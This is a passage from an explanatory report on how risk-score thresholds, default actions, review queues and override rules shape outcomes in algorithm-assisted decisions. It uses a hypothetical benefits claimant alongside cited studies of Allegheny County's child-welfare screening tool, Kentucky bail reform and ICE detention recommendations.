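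Often nobody can say where a threshold came from. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, explain that a threshold can follow from a budget or from weighing the two kinds of error. But they say it is unclear where the cut-offs came from in a widely circulated chart for the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial risk tool. Other thresholds are set by habit. Decision-makers commonly act when a predicted probability exceeds one half, which *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) calls a convention without a clear principle behind it. Institutions also keep old cut-offs for the probability of default, such as 5%, according to *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025).

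The people who will review the alerts can choose the threshold instead. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a programme whose developers show the clinical team how many alerts each of several thresholds would produce, how many would be right and how many cases they would find. The clinicians then choose a threshold, knowing how much work it will give them.

### The cost rule

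Let p be the probability that a claim contains false information. Let Cw be the cost of wrongful action, such as suspending an honest claimant, and Cm the cost of a missed case. If the city acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p and expects a cost of (1 − p) × Cw. If it does nothing, it expects p × Cm. Acting is cheaper when the first amount is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

p > Cw / (Cw + Cm)

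With costs of 1 and 9, the threshold is 10%, so the city would act on many claims that are probably honest. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so costs of 100 and 900 give the same 10%.

The ratio depends on what "acting" means. Values of 1 and 9 may be reasonable if acting means asking Paul to read a file, since an honest claimant loses little by that. Stopping an honest claimant's benefit does much more harm. If that harm is three times the harm of a wrong payment, Cw is 3, Cm is 1 and the threshold is 75%. Every file that Irene's city sends to Paul also starts the ten-day clock towards suspension. The city therefore uses one threshold for both purposes, and a threshold low enough for review is too low for suspension.

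The right threshold can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's card example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment, and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a legitimate one. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above 40%, but a $1,000 payment if the chance is above about 4%. By the same logic, a suspension that could make Irene lose her flat needs stronger evidence than one that delays a small supplement.

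The formula doesn't determine how bad each error is. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) applies it to kidneys from deceased donors in the United States. Offering a hard-to-place kidney outside the waiting-list order may save it from being thrown away, but it passes over patients with higher priority. The paper's main analysis treats risking the loss of a kidney as twice as bad as breaking the order needlessly. It therefore recommends leaving the order once the chance that nobody accepts the kidney within 100 offers exceeds one third. Someone who thought the two errors equally bad would wait until that chance exceeded one half, and transplant records can't show which weighting is right.

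### When the score is not a probability

The rule requires a probability, but the tool's score may only look like one. A score is *calibrated* if events happen as often as it implies, so that 78% of the claims scoring 78 contain false information. Suppose only 40% of them do. If wrongly suspending a claim costs 3 and wrongly paying one costs 1, suspending these claims costs 1.8 each on average and paying them costs 0.4. The city still suspends them, because 78 is above the 75% threshold.

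Such a tool may still rank claims correctly. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple kind of model, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but rank cases correctly. He recommends using data to choose the cut-off.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) measured the effect of poor calibration when a model either handles an item itself or passes it to a person. It counted each human review as a loss of 1 and each wrong automatic action as a loss of 10, so the formula for the cut-off allowed automatic action at 90% confidence or more. With this cut-off, a well-calibrated model had a loss of 0.248 per item, close to the 0.234 it had with a cut-off fitted to data. A badly calibrated model had a loss of 0.99, or 0.79 after a standard correction. Sending every item to a person would have given a loss of 1, so automation was barely better before the correction. Fitted cut-offs are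 less reliable when errors count for far more than reviews, because they then depend on a handful of mistakes. When a wrong action counted as much as 100 reviews, one model had a loss of 0.90 with the fitted cut-off and 0.59 with the formula.

Good calibration on average can also hide differences between groups. A score of 78 might correspond to a 90% probability for most claimants but 50% for people in temporary housing, and the city would treat both groups the same way.

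### The queue behind the threshold

Suppose Paul's team has 30,000 minutes a month for reviews, and a proper review takes 45 minutes. A threshold of 70 flags 500 claims, and a threshold of 60 flags 1,000.

| Flagged claims | Minutes each, shared equally | Proper reviews possible | Claims left without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60 | 500 | 0 |
| 667 | 45 | about 667 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 30 | about 667 | about 333 |

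Lowering the threshold to 60 adds 500 files but gives the team no more time to review them. The team can either spend 30 minutes on every file, which is too little, or review about 667 properly and leave the other 333. In Irene's city, the timer then suspends those 333 claims, so a manager who lowered the threshold to catch more fraud would have created hundreds of suspensions that nobody had considered.

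The cost rule leaves this out because it uses a fixed cost for each flag. Once the team is fully occupied, every extra flag takes 45 minutes away from another claimant.

The extra files also tend to be less productive. *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction* tested a model that predicts which students will withdraw from a course, using 4,359 cases:

| Students alerted | Alerts | Alerts that were right | Withdrawals found |
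|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 435 | 83% | 32% |
| Top 20% | 871 | 67% | 51% |
| Top 30% | 1,307 | 55% | 63% |

About 363 of the first 435 alerts were for students who withdrew, compared with about 218 of the next 436 and about 143 of the 436 after that. If following up with each student took 45 minutes, a team with 30,000 minutes could reach roughly the top 15%.

A tool can raise many alerts and still miss most cases. Liu and colleagues cite an external test of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model raised alerts on 18% of all inpatients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* recommends setting alert thresholds according to the available beds and staff, and warns that doctors stop responding when too many alarms are false.

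### How staff respond when capacity runs out

In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that when a service has limited places, a threshold chosen only from error costs or predictive accuracy is generally not the best one. In their example, 100 people could use a service with 20 places. Each person has a 10% chance of asking for a place, or 60% if the tool flags them. The tool ranks people perfectly by how much they would benefit, on a scale from 0 to 1, and places go at random to those who ask.

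Flagging the top 10 people brings 15 requests for the 20 places, so five stay empty and the total benefit is 9.75. Flagging 20 fills every place and raises the benefit to 14.0. Flagging 30 brings 25 requests, more than there are places, but raises the benefit slightly to 14.2 because the people who benefit most then make up a larger share of those asking. At 40, the benefit falls back to 14.0 as people who would benefit less begin to crowd them out. In this example, empty places reduce the benefit far more than crowding does. The loss from a poor threshold can be larger elsewhere. In a simulation based on sepsis data from eight New York hospitals, commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the achievable benefit.

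If nobody asks for a place without being flagged, the best policy in the model is to give the places to the highest-scoring people. Paul's team receives files only from the tool, so the city would flag about 667 cases. This policy assumes that serving the highest-scoring people is most valuable, which is plausible for treating patients but doubtful for checking a tool's mistakes.

Liu and colleagues consider it unsettled whether people under pressure follow algorithmic recommendations more or less. They report that decision-makers working at capacity become less responsive to the advice because they can no longer act on it. They mention a digital health programme that worked in a pilot but failed in a larger trial, where the limited staff took longer to reach each patient as the number of patients grew. Other studies they cite suggest that people short of resources rely too much on the algorithm,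 because thinking independently takes effort.

Both findings would make sense if overloaded staff do whatever takes less work. They would ignore an alert that requires a nurse to find a bed, but would not challenge a recommendation that takes effect automatically. In Irene's city, suspension requires no work, so an overloaded team would appear to trust the tool. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) points out that research on people working with AI generally leaves out queues and staffing. Reliance on the algorithm also affects the queue, because it changes how fast staff get through cases.

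How people use discretion can also depend on capacity further along the process. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, studied homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, where caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. When exits from transitional housing in the previous week were one standard deviation higher (about four more), the odds that caseworkers sent a household to shelter against the usual pattern fell by 19%. The odds of any departure from the pattern were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, although the weekend's backlog may have contained more unusual cases. The caseworkers had no algorithm, and Pokharel and colleagues inferred the usual pattern from past placements. The study therefore shows how discretion follows vacancies, but not whether it also does so when a tool makes the recommendation.

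### One cut-off or three bands

A city that flags more claims than it can review may decide to automate decisions on the lowest and highest scores. It could automatically pay claims that score below 40, automatically suspend those that score above 74, and send the rest to Paul for review.

| Design | Who reaches a reviewer | Who never does |
|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off at 70 | Claimants at 70 or above, if the team has time | Claimants below 70, whom the city pays |
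| Three bands, divided at 40 and 75 | Claimants from 40 to 74 | Claimants below 40, whom the city pays, and those at 75 or above, whom it suspends |

With a single cut-off, people whose cases nobody reviews get their money, and the public pays for any mistakes. With three bands, Irene's score of 78 suspends her benefit, and Paul never sees the letter from the fire service. In hiring, where a low score counts against the applicant, even a single cut-off can reject people whose applications nobody has read.

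Bands can also develop without anyone designing them. *Meaningful human involvement*, from Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes an employer whose tool rated job applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager was trained to review every score but concentrated on the greens, looked at some ambers and only glanced at the reds before rejecting them. This turned a procedure with one band into one with three, which an auditor could discover by comparing how long managers kept red and green files open. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. It spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, and frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to review low-scoring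 candidates.

### Which cases are worth a review

The cost rule also indicates where Paul's time is most useful. Without a review, the city takes whichever action has the lower expected cost, and a perfect review would save that cost. With a wrong suspension at 3 and a wrong payment at 1:

| Probability of false information | Better action without review | Most that a review can save |
|---|---|---|
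| 10% | Pay | 0.10 |
| 50% | Pay | 0.50 |
| 75% | Either | 0.75 |
| 90% | Suspend | 0.30 |
| 99% | Suspend | 0.03 |

A review is most valuable at the cut-off, where the two actions are equally good and one new fact can change which is better. If a review costs 0.15 in the same units, it is worth doing for cases between 15% and 95%. These costs set the three bands, and automatic suspension applies only above 95%, a much narrower band than 75% and above.

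Errors cluster among uncertain cases. In the student-withdrawal test, the model was wrong in 18.6% of all cases. Setting aside the fifth with the lowest confidence reduced the error rate among the rest to 14.3%, so that fifth contained about 38% of the errors.

Pollack and colleagues define the middle band by uncertainty instead of fixed scores. Two simple models each estimate a range for the chance that a kidney will be accepted early. A model recommends an action only if its whole range is on one side of the cut-off. If neither model makes a recommendation, or the two disagree, the kidney goes to individual review. The simple rules settled 93.5% of 21,574 kidneys and left 6.5% for review. A more complex model, used in place of a human reviewer, was right on 70% of the deferred kidneys, compared with 85% where both simple models had agreed.

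The procedure still decided some of the hardest cases without human review. For 14% of the kidneys, only one of the two models was certain, and the procedure followed that model. In these cases, it was right about 57% of the time when it followed one model and 61% when it followed the other. Requiring both models to agree would have sent about 21% of the kidneys to review, more than three times as many, so an organisation could do this only if it had enough staff.

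Sending uncertain cases to people helps only if people judge those cases better than the tool does. Liu and colleagues therefore favour methods that account for the person's expected performance when dividing up the work. A score far from the cut-off can also be badly wrong. For instance, the registry might have merged Irene's record with someone else's, leading the tool to give her a 99. Reviewers can't detect such an error from the score alone, so a city that uses bands should also have people review a random sample of cases from each end.

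### Decisions made before anyone decides

Paul may review his files with great care and still have little influence on who loses a benefit, because the tool has already chosen the files. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, examine such multi-stage profiling under Article 22 of the European Union's data-protection law, which restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. They identify five complications, which Mireille Hildebrandt's review for Jotwell sets out in more detail:

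- A process may have enough human input overall while a subset of people gets none, as with the red-rated job applicants.
- The law does not make clear where the decision is. In Irene's case it could be the score, the routing to the fraud team or the suspension.
- An effect may count as significant because it could happen or only once it does. A frozen bank account ruins one person and barely inconveniences another. The British regulator's draft guidance, as reported in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, encourages organisations to protect everyone in such cases unless they can reliably tell the two apart.
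- An early automated stage can rule out an outcome before a person becomes involved.
- Concentrating on the last step draws attention away from the earlier ones, which shape the choices that the final decision-maker sees.

In hiring, an early stage can determine the result and affect groups unequally. Suppose 500 people from each of two equally qualified groups apply to a firm. An automated sift passes 80 from the first group and 20 from the second. A careful panel interviews them and hires one in ten from each group, which gives eight hires from the first and two from the second. An audit of the panel would find identical success rates, because the whole difference arose in the sift.

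Automated triage can also determine what type or quality of human judgment a case requires, as *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) describes. If Irene's city gave claims scoring 70 to 80 to a junior clerk and higher ones to an investigator, every claimant would have a human reviewer, but their chance of a correction would depend on their score. Binns and Veale doubt that courts and regulators can derive clear and consistent rules for many such arrangements. An organisation can still count how many people from each group leave the process at each stage, including stages before a person reviews the case.

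### Moving a case across the line

Staff who disagree with a score may change its inputs. Liu and colleagues cite qualitative research on child-welfare risk assessment in which caseworkers manipulated the inputs to get the outcome they wanted or to manage conflict. They had no other way to regain control in a system that limited their discretion. The research does not establish how often this happens. The practice is older than algorithms. Lipsky described veterans' doctors and Boston housing staff who did much the same.

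In Irene's city, a clerk who has read the fire service's letter could record her temporary housing as a postal address instead of a move. Her score might then fall from 78 to 66, and the city would pay her. The clerk would in effect have overridden the tool without filling in a form or asking for sign-off, so the override log would stay empty and the analysts would not learn that their tool flags people whose homes have burned down. The next claimant in her position would need to find an equally sympathetic clerk, and an unsympathetic clerk could use the same discretion to raise a claimant's score above the threshold.

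Hiding the cut-off from staff would make it harder for them to adjust scores precisely, but it would also stop reviewers from seeing which cases are close. A better safeguard is to log every change to an input after the tool first produces a score, and the reason for it. An auditor can also count claims at each score. An unusually high number at 68 and 69, with few at 70 and 71, suggests that someone is moving cases, but the auditor would need to check the files to learn whether staff were correcting errors or doing favours.

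## Choosing what happens if nobody intervenes

Once the threshold marks Irene's claim as suspect, the default action applies unless Paul intervenes. The default also makes one choice more work than the other. Her city requires a reason and a signature to pay her, but not to suspend her claim.

If the default were reversed, Paul would have to do that work to withhold the money rather than to release it. In the override-cost model set out earlier, with blame of 10 for either mistake and effort of 2, this lowers the doubt at which he releases the money from 60% to 40%. When his doubt is between those levels, the outcome depends on the default.

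Effort is only part of the explanation, because staff may also take a default as a sign of what their employer expects.

### Recommendations, pre-selected options and timers

People use the word "default" for three arrangements that affect Irene differently:

| Arrangement | To suspend | To pay | If Paul does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed recommendation: the screen says "suspend" above two empty boxes | Tick a box | Tick the other box | The claim waits |
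| Pre-selected option: the form opens with "suspend" already ticked | Confirm | Change the tick, give a reason, get sign-off | The claim waits |
| Action that runs unless stopped: payment ends on a set date | Nothing | Stop the timer in time, give a reason, get sign-off | Payment ends |

Only the timer produces a decision without a person. This matters most when the office is overloaded, because the timer can then run out before anyone reaches a case, whereas the first two arrangements would leave the case waiting. Delay also has consequences, which depend on whether Irene receives money in the meantime.

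Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used both a pre-selected option and a timer in its child-welfare work. The timer applied to investigations of families, which state law requires the county to finish within 60 days. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) reports that until 15 March 2019, investigations that reached day 60 automatically became open cases, and social workers stayed involved with the families. After a change in state policy, such investigations automatically ended without an open case.

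The share of investigations that led to an open case fell noticeably soon afterwards, but few investigations ran that long. In the periods that Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince studied, 0.5% of the investigations that the county had chosen to open and 2.1% of those that the law required took 60 days or more to reach a decision. The timer may have influenced investigators who were approaching the deadline, but other procedures changed in the same months, and nobody has separated the effects.

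### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The county's pre-selected option comes earlier, when someone calls to report a concern about a child. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every report of abuse. The other reports, about four in five, concern matters such as neglect, truancy or parents' drug use, and hotline staff choose whether to investigate them ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). In August 2016 the county gave hotline staff the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses records of earlier child-welfare contact, jail, courts and other services to produce a score from 1 to 20.

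The first version contained two models. One produced the placement score by estimating the chance that a court would remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated. The other estimated the chance of a further report if the county did not investigate. Staff saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the report.

A placement score of 18 or more brought up the label "mandatory screen-in", but staff could still screen the call out with a supervisor's approval, as De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). A family could have a score of 20 and no default if the score came from the model that predicted further reports. In its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services calls the defaults "nudges" and says it chose them out of concern that the score would otherwise have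 too much power. A supervisor who disagreed with a default had to justify the disagreement in writing.

The county later narrowed this default and added an opposite one for families with low scores:

| From | Default is to investigate | Default is not to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Placement score of 18 or more | No such default |
| November 2018 | Score of 18 or more and a child under 16 | Score of 10 or less and all children 12 or over |
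| October 2019 | Unchanged | Score of 12 or less and all children 7 or over |

The October 2019 rules were still in force in April 2024, when the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described them in a summary of research on the tool. For a family in either group, the screen shows "High-Risk Protocol" or "Low-Risk Protocol" in place of the number, and the software pre-selects the matching decision. Supervisors can change that selection and regularly do. For other families, staff see the number and the software does not pre-select a decision.

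The label keeps the display simple but hides whether a family scored 18 or 20, so a supervisor can't tell when a case only just qualified. Investigators see neither the label nor the score, so they start without the suspicion that a high score might create. Researchers can therefore treat the investigators' findings as a partly independent check on the hotline's choices.

Published descriptions of the rules disagree on two points. The county writes that the high-risk default applies only if there is a child younger than 16, while Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince include 16-year-olds. The county also describes investigating a low-risk family as a supervisor's override, but Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, write that it doesn't need a supervisor's approval. Two of those three researchers built the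 tool. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services), presents the tool as still in use but lists no thresholds or defaults. An auditor would have to check the software settings to learn which rules apply to a 16-year-old today.

### How often the default held

Supervisors overrode the tool on about a quarter of the reports it had marked for investigation, according to *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2018). The county's own figures seem to imply a higher rate, 39%, because it investigated 61% of the reports marked for investigation from December 2016 to November 2018 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, 2019).

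The dates explain little of the gap, because the county's figure for the first full year alone was 63%. Different ways of counting probably explain much of it. Chouldechova and colleagues sorted reports into four outcomes: screened in, screened out, already active and still pending. A new report about a family with an open case could therefore count as neither an investigation nor an override. According to Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, staff typically screened out such reports until September 2017, so the county may have counted them as departures from the default.

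Both figures would be consistent if, out of 100 marked reports, 61 led to an investigation, 25 led to a real override, and the other 14 concerned families who already had a caseworker or were awaiting a decision. This breakdown is inferred from the definitions, since neither source reconciles its figure with the other's. Anyone who quotes an override rate for this tool should say which reports are in the denominator.

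Neither number measures how many decisions the default changed, because staff would have investigated many of these families anyway. They investigated 47% of reports in the next band down, where the software set no default. Chouldechova and colleagues found a sharp fall in screen-outs at a score of 18, but the county concluded in 2019 that the nudges had produced "only minimal additional concurrence" with the model.

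According to the county, staff overrode the tool because many of the high-scoring children were older and the allegations made by phone did not sound like abuse or neglect. The model scored these children highly because of their long histories with child welfare and other services. Hospital data suggested that the high scores were reasonable, since these children were more likely to suffer serious injuries, including self-inflicted ones. But the supervisor had to decide whether the call justified an investigation, while the score estimated how likely the child was to end up in care. A stronger default would have produced more agreement without settling which of these the hotline should assess. The county itself wondered whether some of these teenagers needed a different service altogether.

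The result also depended on which supervisor was on duty, because override rates varied between them. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova found that senior staff were far more likely to choose an investigation than junior staff who saw the same score.

A default can also fail because cases do not reach it. In late 2017, when the hotline was short-staffed and calls were rising, staff began sorting reports by how serious they sounded before running the tool. Some reports in the "likely not serious" pile waited a week or two for a score, which then turned out to be high. The county had not been monitoring for such delays and considered itself lucky to have noticed. It later let supervisors see how long each report had been waiting for its score.

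### What happened to investigations

The first evaluation, by a team at Stanford University, compared about 31,000 children reported in the roughly 18 months before the tool with about 34,000 reported after its full introduction. It found that the share of children investigated did not rise, but that investigations were better targeted. More of the investigated children had a case opened or, if not, were reported again within two months. There was no matching improvement among children the hotline screened out, who were no less likely than before to be reported again.

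Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's second evaluation is more informative about defaults, because by then the county had one at each end of the scale. They compared the period before any tool, January 2015 to July 2016, with a period beginning in late October 2019. They scored the earlier families retrospectively with the newer model and adjusted for age, race, history and other differences:

| Group | Default in the later period | Investigated before the tool | Investigated later |
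|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk protocol | Do not investigate | 33.0% | 25.5% |
| Low score | None | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| Medium score | None | 44.6% | 40.8% |
| High score | None | 52.8% | 51.6% |
| High-risk protocol | Investigate | 55.8% | 77.2% |

The investigation rate rose by about 21 percentage points where the software pre-selected an investigation, but barely moved in the band just below, where staff saw a high number and chose for themselves. The unadjusted rise in the high-risk group was larger, from 51% to 82%. At the bottom of the scale, having a default made little difference.

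The pre-selected option may not explain all 21 points. The county reported that an earlier version of the same nudge had achieved little, and several other things had changed by the second evaluation. The county had rebuilt the model and, at the staff's request, added facts about the current allegation. It had limited the high-risk default to families with a younger child, which removed some of the teenage cases that supervisors used to reject. From July 2019 it also investigated most new reports about families who already had an open case. The pandemic began partway through the later period. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince adjusted for some of this but warn that they can't separate the tool's effect from that of the policies around it. An effective default would produce the pattern in the table, but a better model that staff trusted at the extremes could produce a similar one.

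Places where staff saw a score but no default provide some limited evidence. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States whose case system could display the score in morning screening meetings but not in afternoon ones. Using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, they found that access to the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk families, though this influence faded over time. They found no such effect for higher-risk families, in contrast to Allegheny's 21 points. This comparison also has weaknesses, because the records did not label morning and afternoon meetings before the tool arrived and the two counties differ in many ways besides the default.

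A score can affect outcomes even when it doesn't set a default, so an agency that wants better decisions shouldn't assume it has to pre-select them. In the field experiment reported in *Better Together* (2025), child-protection staff could consult a score or ignore it, and access to the score appears to have reduced maltreatment.

### Racial disparities and the choice of comparison

Before the tool existed, Black children in Allegheny County were already more likely than white children to face an investigation. Critics feared that the tool would widen this gap, because it learns from records in which poor and Black families appear more often.

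Rittenhouse and colleagues tested this on more than 100,000 reports. They compared the gap in investigation rates between reports involving Black and white children before and after August 2016, assuming it would otherwise have stayed the same. The gap was initially 10.9 percentage points and narrowed by 2.0 points. Among families with the same score, it narrowed by 2.7 points, almost half of the earlier gap among those families. The gap narrowed most at the highest scores, where most families fell under the default and a gap of 10.6 points shrank by 8.8.

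The default is a plausible cause. When the software proposes investigating every family above a certain score, a supervisor who would have treated two such families differently has to justify the difference. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found smaller racial gaps in later case openings and removals from home among investigated families. As a check, they looked at abuse reports that the county must always investigate, where the tool could not have affected the screening decision. The gaps there did not close in the same way.

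Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's figures are less reassuring. In their raw data, the difference in investigation rates between Black and white children grew from about 7 percentage points to about 13. After they adjusted for score group and other characteristics, the difference shrank from 5.0 to 3.4 points, but the change was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The county's 2024 summary lists this in its results table as a 32% reduction and omits the uncertainty.

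A default can close the racial gap in investigations among families with the same score but widen the gap overall. Suppose that 40% of Black children and 20% of white children in a hypothetical county have high scores, and that staff always investigate 40% of the children without high scores in both groups. Before the default, staff investigate 60% of high-scoring Black children and 50% of high-scoring white children, so the overall rates are 48% and 42%. The default raises both high-score rates to 80%. Staff now investigate Black and white families with the same score at the same rate, but the overall rates are 56% and 48%, so the overall gap has grown from 6 points to 8.

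Whether that is progress depends on what the scores measure. A larger overall gap may be justified if the scores reflect real danger to children equally well in both groups. But if they partly reflect how closely the authorities have watched a family in the past, the default causes families to be investigated again partly because they were watched before. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince point out that nobody knows the true rate of maltreatment in either group, so a narrower gap is not necessarily fairer. Much of the narrowing at high scores came from investigating more white families, and Rittenhouse and colleagues do not claim that families were better off as a result.

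Part of the dispute with critics comes from using different comparisons. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the decisions of staff using the tool with those the tool would have produced alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the county never meant to run the tool alone, and they compare staff using it with staff who worked without it. Both findings can be true, because staff using the tool may produce smaller disparities than either staff without it or the tool alone. The comparison with the tool alone gives designers a reason to keep overrides possible even if the default reduces disparities on average.

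Other objections would apply even if the results were perfectly equal. The county's summary describes discussion groups with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others, in which participants said that such tools add to a feeling of surveillance and that the money would do more good if it went to families. The county replies that many of the concerns did not appear justified. Its outcome studies address the charge that the tool increased disparities better than they address the complaint about surveillance, which is about how much the county should investigate at all.

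### Kentucky's presumption of release

Allegheny's high-risk default favours intervention, whereas Kentucky's 2011 bail reform made release without money bail the presumptive choice for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. The law backed this choice, which was displayed as a recommendation.

The law changed behaviour less than its supporters hoped. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that the kind of bail judges set changed markedly, but the number of people released before trial rose only slightly. Even these changes eroded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Missed court dates and offences by released defendants also rose somewhat.

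Stevenson's result is compatible with Albright's finding that the recommendation itself made judges more lenient near the cut-off. Albright isolated the recommendation's effect on the type of bail, while Stevenson followed the whole system. Some defendants released without paying would previously have paid bail and gone home too, so a large change in bail conditions need not reduce detention much. De-Arteaga and colleagues, reviewing several pretrial reforms, attribute disappointing results largely to differences in how far judges complied.

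Albright's suggested explanation, a reduction in blame, matters because a judge's two possible mistakes are not equally visible. A judge may read in the newspaper about a crime committed by someone they released, but will probably never find out that someone they jailed would have caused no trouble. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a judge thinks there is a 10% chance that a release will end badly, and expects blame of 10 if it does and 0.5 for an unnecessary detention. The expected blame is then 1.0 for release and 0.45 for detention, so a judge who wants to avoid blame chooses detention. If the legislature has recommended release, the blame for a bad outcome might fall to 4. The expected blame for release would then be 0.4, and the same judge would choose release.

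A recommendation to detain would not simply have the opposite effect, because it would add a written warning against mistaken release, which is already the more visible error. That would make release riskier for a judge who had been inclined to be lenient. A designer who wants staff to risk the visible error, because avoiding it does too much hidden harm, has more reason to support them with a lenient default.

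The protection did not reach all defendants equally. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Albright, which found that racial disparities in release without money bail grew after the reform. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, and judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, a supervisor had to give a written reason to override the default, and the default was associated with smaller gaps among high-scoring families. In Kentucky, judges could depart from the presumption with almost no effort, and they did so unevenly. Two cases can't establish that the effort required to override made the difference, but an organisation that makes overriding easy should at least track who benefits from overrides.

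### When the tool can no longer recommend release

An agency can change a default without changing the scores or the thresholds. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and detains people for breaches of immigration law, has used the Risk Classification Assessment since 2013. The tool estimated how likely a person was to abscond or endanger the public, and recommended either detention or release. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had removed the "release" recommendation in 2017. An ICE spokesman said officers could still override the tool.

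Officers therefore kept the same formal authority to release people, but they now had to do so against the tool's recommendation or without its support, however low the person's risk. According to a lawsuit filed in 2020 by the New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, the New York ICE office released about 47% of the people it rated low risk between 2013 and June 2017. From then until September 2019, it released about 3%.

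We can't attribute all of that fall to the software. The new administration had made detention a priority in 2017, and officers who knew this might have detained more people whatever the tool recommended. The change to the tool was probably more a way of carrying out the policy than a cause of it. An auditor could still easily miss the change, because a test of the risk scores' accuracy would give the same result before and after it. The auditor has to ask for a list of every recommendation the tool can produce, with the date of each change. If a lawful decision is missing from the list, staff can make it only by overriding the tool.

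### Choosing the default

The designer first has to decide which mistake the organisation would rather make when nobody reviews a case. Suppose Irene's city leaves 333 flagged claims unreviewed in a month, and 60% of them contain false information. If a wrong suspension does 3 units of harm and a wrong payment does 1, as before, suspending all the claims does about 400 units of harm and paying them all does about 200. The city should therefore pay, even though most of the claims contain false information. Suspension would be the better default only if the share of false claims were above the 75% threshold worked out earlier.

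How much harm a mistake does also depends on whether anyone will notice and correct it. Irene will complain if her money stops, but an appeal takes time, and she may lose her flat before she wins. A claimant who receives too much will probably stay silent, though the city can recover some of the money later. A small child can't complain that nobody investigated. Allegheny's rules make some allowance for this. The default is to investigate a high-scoring family if any child is under 16. A low-scoring family gets the opposite default only if every child is at least seven.

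The next decision is whether the default should expire, either in a single case or altogether. On day ten, Irene's city could send her unopened file to a manager and keep paying her. Delay would then cost the city money, which would give it a reason to provide enough reviewers. It would be sensible to limit these extensions, since the city could otherwise keep paying some fraudulent claims for months. The rule itself could lapse after a year unless somebody renews it with new figures. Allegheny County changed its model and the reach of its defaults several times between 2016 and 2019, and a default that suited one version could easily have stayed in force after that version was replaced. The effects in Kentucky and in Haim and Vaithianathan's county faded, which is another reason to measure again after the first few months.

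Some cases should have no pre-selected answer. Allegheny County leaves decisions on mid-range scores to staff, and in 2017 about one report in ten had no score, mostly because the county held too little data on the family. Irene's city could do the same for any claim that comes with a document the tool has not read, such as the letter from the fire service. Paul would see the facts and two empty boxes. He would have to give a written reason for either choice, because requiring one only for payment would still favour suspension.

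If the city removes the pre-selected tick from the form, it still needs a rule for what happens while a claim awaits a decision. If Paul is ill for three weeks, the city must already have decided whether Irene receives her benefit during that time. For claims like hers, it could continue the payments, give the file to a second reviewer after ten days, and record that nobody has yet made a decision.

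## Deciding how much overriding to allow

The city should make overriding easy if the tool is usually wrong when Paul disagrees with it about a claim, and limit overriding if Paul is usually wrong, because his overrides would then mostly replace correct decisions with mistakes. Whoever writes the rule needs to know whether overrides add information the tool lacks, such as the letter from the fire service, or introduce errors.

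### Why overrides are hard to judge

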